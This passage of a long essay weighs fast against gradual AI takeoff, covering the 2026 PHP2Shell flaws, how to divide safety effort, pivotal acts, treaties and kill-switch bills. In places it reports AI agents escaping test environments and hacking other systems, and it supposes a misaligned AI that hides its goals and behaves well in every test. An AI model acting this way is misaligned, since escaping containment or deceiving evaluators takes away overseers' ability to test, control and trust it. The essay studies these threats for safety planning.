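A bleaker argument is that humans might die out within 10 to 80 years of a smooth takeoff, even if the early AIs are fairly kind and good defences stop every attempted takeover. AIs can copy and modify themselves quickly, so some lineages will put growth ahead of everything else. Once all the resources in the solar system are claimed, those lineages will tend to displace the rest. For humans to survive, the AIs would have to stay kind through an immense amount of change, even if it took only a few decades in human time.

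The early AIs could prevent this by agreeing on a lasting safeguard while those that cared about people still held most of the power. The argument is speculative, since it assumes that competition would either begin before any such agreement or eventually break it. If it is right, though, slower progress would only postpone the danger.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, defenders with AI help faced a real emergency. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, contained two serious flaws that a stranger could have used to take control of a server. Researchers named the flaws PHP2Shell.

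*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes security flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers found several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a different group used AI to help turn them into working attacks and warned the foundation that maintains PHP. The foundation released emergency patches on 21 October.

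According to Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026), government agencies and media organisations were among those that responded that day, and operators around the world took services offline as a precaution. By then, defenders had almost lost their lead over attackers. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches appeared. But nobody had reported mass exploitation by late October, and on 30 October Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

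The PHP episode supports Buterin's view of software. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did. AI also helped defenders test the repairs. But the defenders' delay before the emergency supports Yudkowsky. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the bug two years earlier. The defenders had enough time to fix it, but they acted only after somebody showed them a working attack.

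Software is also unusually easy to defend. One organisation could write the fix, anyone could copy it almost instantly, and most websites could survive a day offline. Even so, Sandle (2026) argues in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox* that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. If operators patched half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, about 6 per cent of the original number would still be vulnerable after four weeks, and attackers could use AI to look for them. Defending buildings against a pandemic would be far slower, because workers would have to install the equipment one building at a time.

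A successful defence can also lead people to take the warning less seriously. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. No AI was working against its own users in this emergency, so it did not test that harder problem.

### Agents outside their test environments

Incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 came closer to that problem. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The gradual view predicts this kind of early failure. The agents caused no catastrophe, and outsiders learned of the incidents because the companies disclosed them.

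By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. About seven weeks later, on 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

That is fast for a regulator, and in a takeoff lasting several years, the regulator would have plenty of time to respond a second and third time. In a takeoff lasting weeks, the AI would have reached superintelligence before the investigation began. Even at one software doubling a month, AI would be about three times as good after seven weeks. An investigation alone also doesn't make an AI safer. Some lawyers argue that, because of an exemption for research, the law doesn't apply to this kind of testing.

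### Which threats leave time

Defenders need time to notice a threat, agree on a response, develop it and deploy it everywhere it is needed. How much time they have depends on the threat as well as the speed of the takeoff.

| Threat | How much a gradual takeoff helps | What could still defeat the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | A great deal, because repairs spread within days | The attacker's AI is far better, or operators do not install the repairs |
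| Engineered pandemics | A great deal, if work on air, tests and vaccines begins years earlier | Nobody pays for the work before the first attack |
| Secretly built molecular machines | Somewhat, because people can set up monitoring in advance | Preparation may take only months, and the strike leaves no time to respond |
| A misaligned AI that people trust | Only if people discover its goals before they depend on it | The AI behaves well in every test and helps to design the defences |
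| Gradual disempowerment | It leaves years, but no obvious moment at which to act | Everyone who resists loses out to competitors who do not |

The speed of a takeoff therefore does not determine how hard it is to defend against. People handled the PHP emergency well even though it developed within days, while nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, which could take decades.

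Suppose that dangerous AI is five years away and that protecting buildings against a pandemic takes three years. People then have two years to decide to start. A two-year takeoff would count as gradual, but if people waited for it to begin before acting, they would start a year too late.

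## How should effort be divided when the speed is unknown?

People have to start preparing before they know how fast takeoff will be, and they have limited money and few researchers. Spending the most on the most likely case can be a mistake when that case is already well covered. A town with more fires than floods might do best to spend its next pound on flood barriers if it already has a good fire brigade.

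Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of Oxford applied this reasoning to AI in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014). They expected a gradual takeoff to attract far more safety work than a fast one. Public concern might match concern about climate change, and total safety work might reach hundreds of times what people had done before. Researchers would also know much more about the kind of AI they faced, which might make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely mostly on work they had already finished. An extra year of research would therefore make more difference there, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that technical researchers should generally focus on fast takeoffs.

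They gave different advice about strategy, because strategic choices can change the speed of takeoff. A gradual takeoff looks safer, so people should try to make one more likely. Anyone who assumes a fast takeoff will overlook chances to prevent it.

The 2014 essay's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, and so especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. Some safety researchers had argued against building it for that reason. But an AI that is hard to understand might also find it harder to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would consider only the danger. In later work, Byrnes instead expects brain-like AI to produce a very sharp takeoff. He and the 2014 essay could both be right that the choice of design affects the speed, but nobody yet knows in which direction.

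### The marginal-value formula

The argument about research depends on marginal value, which is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the total effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. Let *p* be the probability of a case and *E* the total effort that everyone will ever put into it, including people who join later. Let *k* be its tractability, meaning how much a given percentage increase in effort helps. The case then contributes *p* × *k* × ln *E*, plus a constant, to the overall chance of success. Differentiating with respect to *E* gives

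marginal value = *p* × *k* / *E*

Suppose that a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.1 and will receive 1 unit of effort, while a gradual takeoff has a probability of 0.9 and will receive 100 units. If both are equally tractable, with *k* equal to 1, an extra unit is worth 0.1 in the fast case and 0.009 in the gradual case. An extra unit of work on the fast case is therefore about 11 times as valuable, even though that case is one-ninth as likely. The advantage disappears if work on the fast case is less than about one-eleventh as tractable.

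Cotton-Barratt defends the assumption of logarithmic returns in a series of essays on how to prioritise research. He imagines a field where some problems take one year of work, some ten and some a hundred, with about as many problems at each level and no link between difficulty and usefulness. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each level takes about ten times as much work as the one before and brings about the same benefit. The results are similar if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and so work on all of them at once. In one of his simulations, increasing the resources fivefold cut the marginal return to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns.

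He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gave the example of a Covid vaccine. Doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot. If safety in a fast takeoff also requires a large minimum effort, a few extra researchers will achieve less than the formula suggests.

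The elevenfold advantage also shrinks as people put more effort into the fast case. Returns are highest when total effort is divided in proportion to *p* × *k*, which in the example means one unit for the fast case to every nine for the gradual case. A donor with 5 units to give would do best to put them all into the fast case. A donor with 20 would do best to put about 11 into the fast case and 9 into the gradual case.

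### Which input decides the answer

| Change to the example | Value of work on the fast case, relative to the gradual case |
|---|---|
| No change | 11 times |
| Fast takeoff has a probability of 50 per cent | 100 times |
| Fast takeoff has a probability of 1 per cent | About equal |
| Gradual takeoff receives 1,000 units of effort | 111 times |
| Gradual takeoff receives 10 units | 1.1 times |
| Both receive the same effort | One ninth |
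| Work on fast takeoff is 10 times less tractable | 1.1 times |
| Work on fast takeoff is 100 times less tractable | One ninth |

Work on the fast case comes out ahead in the original example only because of the difference in effort. If effort were equal, work on the gradual case would be nine times as valuable. The probability of a fast takeoff also matters, but two people who put it at 10 and 50 per cent would both favour the fast case if they accepted the other figures.

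Tractability could easily reverse the answer. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a problem that people have a 10 per cent chance of solving if they double their effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the effort for the same chance, while a single doubling would almost certainly solve one ten times more tractable. The essay argues that most problems worth considering lie between these extremes, a hundredfold range that leaves ample room for an elevenfold difference.

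Later work helps only if it addresses the right problem. AI companies have good reason to fix faults that annoy their customers, but less reason to look for faults that customers never see, such as an AI that has learned to hide its goals. A gradual takeoff could therefore bring a hundred times as much work on visible faults and very little on hidden ones. Someone who studies hidden faults might do more good than the average for a gradual takeoff suggests, so the formula is more useful for comparing particular problems than for comparing whole takeoffs.

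In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) goes further than the 2014 essay and argues that a sudden takeoff by one project is the main reason for society to work on AI risk early. Without such a takeoff, he expects law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain AI much as they restrain companies and nations, which are already more powerful than most individuals. He also expects that the first advanced AIs would be weak and that people could learn to control them once they existed.

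*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies that there are other reasons to hurry. Some safety research, such as how to protect buildings against a pandemic, might have to begin years before the takeoff, no matter how many people join later. Hanson also thought the AI he was writing about might be decades or centuries away, and he advised waiting for real examples. By 2026 researchers had capable AI systems to study, so that advice gives much less reason to delay.

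### When the fast case looks hopeless

Preparing for a scenario does little good if people will almost certainly fail in it anyway. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* models the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. If *q* is the current chance of success, the slope is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). A small advance in safety research therefore helps about 25 times as much when the chance is 50 per cent as when it is 1 or 99 per cent.

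If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, this slope replaces tractability in the formula. Suppose people have a 50 per cent chance of success in the gradual case. If their chance in the fast case is about 2.3 per cent, the fast case loses its elevenfold advantage. At 10 per cent, the advantage is still fourfold.

According to the essay, this idea appears in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where one character thinks a careless project is so unlikely to build a secure system that helping it make small improvements isn't worth her time. Optimists and pessimists should therefore choose different work even if they agree about the speed of takeoff. People who think catastrophe is less likely than not should concentrate on cases that are worse than they expect, and those who think it is more likely than not should concentrate on cases that are better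 than they expect.

A reader raised a similar point about the 2014 essay, and someone replied that it should make only a modest difference, because no argument about the difficulty of the problem is very robust. A calculation supports this. If someone gives equal weight to 1, 10 and 50 per cent chances of success in the fast case, the average slope is nearly half the maximum, mostly because of the 50 per cent possibility. That leaves the fast case with a fivefold advantage, so someone would need to be confident that it is hopeless before dismissing it.

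A lack of ideas would be a more serious obstacle than bad odds. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to attack these problems. In a comment on the tractability essay, a reader recalled Rob Bensinger describing the view of Yudkowsky's institute similarly: "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". If that view is right, more people working on existing ideas would add little, but searching for new ones might still be worthwhile.

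### How far to plan for the worst

Security engineers have a different reason to prepare for bad cases, which is that an adversary will look for them. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten clever people checking a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers. The AI would probably find something harmful that they had missed, even though most possible plans are harmless, because it is looking for the exceptions.

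This argument applies to what a misaligned AI does, but not to how fast takeoff happens. The speed depends on facts such as how quickly good ideas run out, and nobody chooses those facts to defeat human plans. A defence should therefore cover any weakness an AI could find, but people can still weigh a takeoff within hours by its probability.

Another reason to plan for a fast takeoff is that a safety method that needs no time for correction would also work in a slow takeoff. Cryptographers use the same reasoning when they design codes as if an eavesdropper read every message, because a code that survives this will also work when nobody is listening. But a safety method that works without time for correction may be much harder to find than one that uses the extra time, and people searching for the harder solution might miss the easier one.

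None of this justifies treating an unlikely danger as certain. In 2001 Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, reportedly considered a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to Risk Management's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), he said that "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty in the formula would give the danger a hundred times too much weight.

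Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects that worst-case thinking ignores the downsides of the response and can justify any policy or its opposite. Aeroplanes that fly near volcanic ash might crash, but if they stay on the ground, transplant organs will not arrive and patients will die. Fear of a takeoff within hours could likewise justify either banning AI research or hurrying to build a safe AI before anyone builds a dangerous one.

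The marginal-value formula avoids Cheney's mistake because it accounts for probability, but it can still lead to absurd recommendations. If a far-fetched scenario has a probability of one in a million and receives a millionth of a unit of effort, dividing probability by effort gives a marginal value of 1, ten times that of the fast case in the example. This happens because the formula assumes logarithmic returns, which cannot hold at such tiny levels of effort. If every case first needs one unit of effort to get started, one simple correction is to divide by *E* + 1 instead. The far-fetched scenario's marginal value then becomes negligible, while the fast case keeps an advantage of between five and six times.

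Tiny probabilities cause more trouble when someone multiplies them by enormous stakes. If extinction is bad enough, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it could seem to outweigh every ordinary use of money. Comparing fast and gradual takeoffs mostly avoids this problem, because either could end in extinction and the stakes largely cancel out. The problem returns if someone argues that a one-in-a-million version of the nanotechnology scenario deserves the whole budget. The same argument could be made for a different one-in-a-million scenario, so the size of the stakes cannot settle which scenario should get the money.

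Small dangers can add up. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* suggests there may be a hundred ways to fail that each sound far-fetched, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data, and that preventing them is probably worth some people's time.

### Work that affects both cases

In the example, work on one case is useless in the other. If half of every unit of work also counted towards the other case, a unit on the fast case would be worth 0.1 plus half of 0.009, or about 0.105, and a unit on the gradual case would be worth 0.009 plus half of 0.1, or 0.059. The fast case's elevenfold advantage would shrink to less than twofold, so the choice would matter much less.

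Some work on fast takeoffs could do harm by making one more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build AI that improves itself. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 20 per cent in a fast takeoff and 60 per cent in a gradual one. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 10 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome is 56 per cent. Now suppose a research programme raises the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff from 20 to 23 per cent, but its publications also raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 10 to 11 per cent. The overall chance of a good outcome then falls slightly, to 55.9 per cent.

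Strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because someone who assumed one was coming would see no value in making it less likely. On the same figures, halving the probability of a fast takeoff would raise the overall chance of survival to 58 per cent, the same as doubling people's chance of surviving one.

Real events may not fit either case. AI could improve gradually for years and then much faster over a few months, much as the doublings speed up in the simple model of self-improvement. A plan that relied on governments to respond would fail at the end, while a plan that expected no warning would waste the years of weaker AI. Having a plan for each case does not guarantee that either will work in a mixture of the two. A plan that works reasonably well in both cases is more likely to work when events are unexpected, even if it is not the best for either.

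### Early and late AI

Some people similarly argue that safety work should concentrate on the possibility that powerful AI comes very soon, because fewer people would have prepared and the risk of takeover would be higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines "leverage" as how much good some effort would do if a given future came about, regardless of how likely that future is.

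Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, which the marginal-value formula leaves out. It estimates that this value is 30 to 50 per cent higher if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because a very early date makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. At the upper end of the estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

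Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, so they should focus on the earlier date. Donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Money and staff can also grow in the meantime. Forethought notes that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to between two and six times their current size over eight years.

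These figures concern dates, but Forethought expects an early arrival and a fast takeoff to go together. If success were worth 1.5 times as much in a gradual takeoff, the elevenfold advantage in the 2014 argument would fall to about sevenfold. The difference between researchers and donors matters more, because the formula treats every unit of effort as equally useful in both cases. A researcher who is ready now might rightly prepare for a fast takeoff while a donor saves for a gradual one.

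Ord returns to the problem in *Broad Timelines* (2026), twelve years after his essay with Cotton-Barratt. He gives an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging against an early arrival to betting on one. He estimates that a book that takes five years to have an effect has only a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value.

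One reader replied that most people should still focus on early AI, partly because work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. If the same holds for speed, work on a fast takeoff keeps nearly all its advantage because it is more likely to stay useful in the other case, though nobody has measured how much of it would.

### Is a fast takeoff still neglected?

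The 2014 argument assumed that people would do little safety work before a fast takeoff. That was a fair description of the field at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that two of the institutes working on the problem each had an annual budget of about $1 million. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the largest research group had seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

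*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worked on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. These figures are rough guesses based on staff pages and publications, but the field has clearly grown. One reader, recalling 2015, thought that at most 30 people were researching catastrophic risks from AI that year.

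Funding has grown too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder it lists, is more than doubling its donations in 2026. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

All this work will exist before a takeoff of any speed, so it narrows the relative gap in effort between the two cases. If the one unit of effort in the example stood for 30 people, 1,100 people would be about 37 units. Adding the extra 36 units to both cases gives 37 for the fast case and 136 for the gradual one. With every other figure unchanged, work on the gradual case then becomes 2.4 times as valuable as work on the fast case.

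However, a gradual takeoff might attract far more people than the example assumed. With a 10 per cent probability of a fast takeoff and equal tractability, the fast case deserves priority if a gradual takeoff would bring more than nine times as much total effort. Measured roughly by headcount, that threshold is about 10,000 people. Readers of the 2025 estimate compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which involved about 3,000 researchers, and the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people. A safety field the size of the Human Genome Project would favour work on the gradual case by about three to one, while one the size of Apollo would favour the fast case by about forty to one. Forethought also expects that a slower takeoff would give people longer to use human-level AIs as safety researchers, which could raise the total effort much further.

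Current work is also divided very unevenly. Most of it concerns the language models that companies already sell. Much of this work might help if those models improved greatly within months, but it would help less with the compact, brain-like AI that Byrnes fears. The 2025 estimate lists one person, Byrnes, as working on the safety of brain-like AI. It lists eight more in active groups working on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of goals and decisions that does not depend on how an AI is built.

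Dividing fast takeoff into these two kinds changes the answer again. In the table, all three cases are equally tractable. The 30 per cent probability matches Lifland's estimate for a takeoff of under a year. The other probabilities and the size of the gradual effort are illustrative.

| Case | Probability | People working on it | Value of one more person, relative to the gradual case |
|---|---|---|---|
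| Sudden takeoff from a new, brain-like design | 2% | 10 | 59 times |
| Takeoff within months from language models | 30% | 1,100 | 8 times |
| Gradual takeoff | 68% | 20,000 | 1 |

The 2014 premise therefore still describes the most sudden kind of takeoff much better than a takeoff from language models. But 59 is the least reliable figure in the table, because logarithmic returns may not hold for such a small field. Work on brain-like AI could easily be much less tractable too, since researchers would have to make an algorithm safe before anyone had discovered it.

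## What would each assumption have people do?

People who expect a sudden takeoff have to finish their safety work before it starts, or stop anyone from starting it. People who expect a gradual takeoff can leave part of the work until they have more capable AI to study. Both groups make demands on the same few companies and governments, and some of those demands conflict.

### Solve the problem first, or stop the race

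For years the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mostly tried to solve the problem first, by looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a solution would not be enough by itself, because he expected that two years after one project became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. Whoever built the first safe AI would therefore have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single task large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

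His example was to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He did not recommend this, and used it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. Nanomachines would have to find and burn the chips wherever they were, and an AI that could design such machines could also kill everyone. He believed no safer task would do, because any AI powerful enough to stop a careless company from building a dangerous AI six months later would itself be dangerous.

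A pivotal act makes sense only if the takeoff leaves one project far ahead. Rivals three months behind might be able to resist, and a government that learned of a plan to destroy its computers would have good reason to strike first. Yudkowsky wrote that every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for mainstream political debate. The idea is now mainly of historical interest, because the institute wants governments to achieve the same end by treaty rather than have an AI impose it by force.

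Its researchers drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. Because the governments do not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners do with them. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using the AI they already have.

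The treaty includes the ban on research because a limit on computation weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, a training run at the legal limit achieves 32 times as much after five years. If the ban stretches the doubling time to four years, the same run achieves only 2.4 times as much. The researchers who proposed the treaty think it would be sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept that better methods could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

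A halt protects people equally well whether a takeoff would last hours or years, provided governments agree to it in time. How long the halt would have to last is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, understands Yudkowsky to believe that people would probably fail even with a ten-year pause and human-level AI to help them, but Shlegeris disagrees. In an online discussion, someone argued that even a 15 per cent chance of needing much longer made an indefinite halt basically necessary. Shlegeris replied that this leaves an 85 per cent chance of not needing it, and that the most useful work might be on those cases. He also thinks people can change how AI companies behave, and reduce the risk substantially, without relying on governments.

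### Learn from each generation

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capabilities should not jump sharply if computing power and research effort rise gradually. If that holds, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of AI and find most of the flaws before the next one arrives.

But smooth progress can still be very fast. If software doubled weekly, a company that tested its models every three months would see 13 doublings between tests, an improvement of about 8,000 times. To keep the steps between tests small, it would have to test after each doubling and wait for the results before going on.

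Companies that follow this approach release models in stages, study how they fail in ordinary use and correct the next version. This also gives governments time to write rules for systems that exist. The companies plan to have AI do much of the safety research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) provides some evidence on that last part. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

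The agents had a score to improve, however, whereas much of safety research is deciding what to measure. *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested this kind of judgement by asking models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, give or take about 5 points on 92 pairs, so the best model did only slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

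In 2026, AI could greatly speed up safety work once people had defined the problem. People would have time to define the problems in a gradual takeoff, but in a takeoff of days, the AI would have to choose the problems as well as work on them, and nobody would have time to check its choices.

### Who does the work

Shlegeris argued in 2022 that the speed of takeoff changes who does the safety research. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, and the people who already worry about extinction do most of the research. If it is slow, many of the same problems appear in ordinary products, and companies pay large numbers of people to fix them. In that case, he argued, those who worry about extinction should predict what the companies will leave undone and work on that. He called this "a weird collaboration across time" with researchers who do not share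 that worry. He had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several proposed safety methods anyway, such as having AI help people check the work of other AI.

One researcher replied that companies would train their systems to hide problems, so the danger might not become more obvious even in a slow takeoff. Shlegeris expected that users would still notice small faults and that small catastrophes would persuade more people. The events of July 2026 support him at least in showing that incidents can draw attention, since two members of Congress introduced a bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). They don't show that anyone will find the faults that companies have trained their systems to hide.

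Byrnes objected that some research takes years no matter how many people work on it. Everyone with a supercomputer would also have to understand and accept the results, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. His objection does not count against Shlegeris's division of labour for problems that a large workforce can solve quickly.

### Release early or hold back

Suppose a company improves its best model every two months. If it releases only the last version each year, the public sees one large step instead of six small ones, and nobody outside the company learns anything from the first five versions. But each release also shows rivals what is possible and earns money for the next model.

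People who expect a sudden takeoff worry more about the competition, because early lessons help little if the dangerous system is very different. People who expect a gradual takeoff value those lessons more, and can also argue that holding a model back may achieve little because a rival may soon release something similar. Government testers inside the company could provide some of the warning a release would give without helping its rivals, but the public would get no practice in living with the new system.

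A delay can also make a later jump larger. If companies stop training large models but factories keep making chips, the result is a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that somebody could suddenly use. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and governments ban large training runs for three years. When the ban ends, a company could train a model with eight times as much computation as the last one. Without the ban, it would have reached the same level in three yearly steps, with time to study each new model.

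Governments could avoid this overhang by limiting the number of chips as well. Chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain that crosses several countries, so a few of those countries could slow it for everyone. People who support a delay have to say what they want to delay, because a ban on training alone is the kind most likely to turn a gradual takeoff into a sudden one.

### Is it safer to hurry?

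OpenAI once used the same reasoning to argue for moving quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the "safest quadrant" was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument for this view. Neither of its two writers worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument, but both found it stronger than they had expected.

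They start from the claim that a gradual takeoff is safer, and argue that takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it starts early. When they wrote, only a handful of laboratories led the field, all Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Such companies might coordinate more easily than a larger and more varied group, and they were easy to identify because they needed so much computing power. If takeoff started later, there might be more spare computing power, and so a larger jump in AI capabilities.

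Next they argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study very capable systems and governments tend to act only once they can see a problem. They would therefore accept losing some years beforehand to gain some months during takeoff. Finally, their argument requires that people be able to survive even this favourable case. They suggest that laboratories could slow down together if tests reveal a danger, and that AI assistants could help with the safety research. They admit this is the part they understand least.

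One reader suggested that a six-month pause might gain six months at today's level of AI but lose about three months at a more advanced level, because hardware would keep improving during the pause. The pause would then be a mistake if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months before it. Another reader guessed that, for safety research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it. In that case, the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

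The same numbers are a strong argument for pausing later. An extra month is worth the most at the most dangerous stage, so people should save their willingness to stop until then. But they would have to recognise that stage and be able to stop in time. They could probably do neither in a takeoff that lasted days, so anyone who expects such a fast takeoff has good reason to prefer the early pause.

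Other readers objected that a company can choose whether to hurry but can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. One of them imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, where a fast takeoff is possible and safety is hard, hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero. In the second, where spare computing power matters a great deal and safety is merely tricky, hurrying raises the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. On average, hurrying raises it from 3 to 25 per cent. Nearly all of that gain comes from the guess of 50 per cent. If hurrying raised the chance in the second world only from 5 to 6 per cent, the gain would just balance the loss in the first.

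Another reader tentatively preferred a long wait followed by a fast takeoff. A long wait gives people time to solve the technical problem, and a fast takeoff leaves companies less time to compete by releasing unsafe systems.

The argument has also weakened since 2023. In 2024 a critic objected that Altman's ambition to make more chips undercut OpenAI's safety strategy, which relied on spare computing power being scarce. By 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, so coordination among Western companies would no longer be enough. The point about spare computing power still holds, but it supports limiting chips at least as well as it supports hurrying.

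### Measures that help at either speed

Some measures would be useful in either kind of takeoff, though a few would do little once a takeoff of days had begun.

**Limits on the pace of self-improvement.** A government could forbid a company to use a new model for AI research until outside testers had approved it. Suppose that ten doublings of software separate a useful AI from a dangerous one, and that each doubling needs an approval that takes two weeks. Progress that would have taken ten days would then take at least 20 weeks. Of the four measures, only this one would slow the takeoff itself, but it would have to be in force before the takeoff began, and the testers would have to be able to prevent the next step. They would also need a way to measure self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to one proposed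 federal framework because there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, and because the companies would help to develop the tests.

**Tracking large computing clusters.** A register of data centres lets officials see who could train a dangerous model and check whether a company is keeping an agreement. If takeoff took only days, a register that owners update monthly would be out of date. It would still show officials which buildings to disconnect, if they already had the legal power and means to do so. It would not help against the compact, brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which might run on a few unregistered machines.

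**Screening of DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and can check who the customer is. Screening can delay an AI's actions, though not its thinking. The first parts of a molecular machine might not resemble any listed dangerous sequence, so the customer check would matter more. If that check added a week to each order, the three rounds of protein work in the twelve-week schedule would take six weeks instead of three. The delay would be just as long after a takeoff of days, but an AI could avoid it by finding one supplier that skipped the check.

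**Protected reporting.** Employees will probably see an AI begin to improve itself before anyone outside the company does. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would protect AI whistleblowers and require large developers to report critical safety incidents. A takeoff that lasted only days would probably end before officials could respond to such a report. An employee could do more good by reporting the company's decision to let an AI run its research unsupervised, before the company acted on it.

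The defensive technologies that Buterin favours, such as cleaner indoor air, also belong on this list, but they take years to install.

A government could prepare for the fastest cases by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or switch off their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If a takeoff lasted only hours, that consultation could take too long, and the AI might already be running somewhere else.

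The US government has had to improvise at least once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable, one of Anthropic's models, because of a reported vulnerability. The research group LawAI argues that officials were apparently caught by surprise and relied on legal powers not designed for advanced AI. Whether or not the decision was wise, LawAI wants Congress to create powers designed for that purpose. Improvised action can be quick, but a company that doubts it is lawful may challenge it in court, and a takeoff could finish before the court holds its first hearing.

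### Where the policies of 2026 fit

The most detailed plan to make a takeoff gradual is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it describes what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, but they delay it until 2040.

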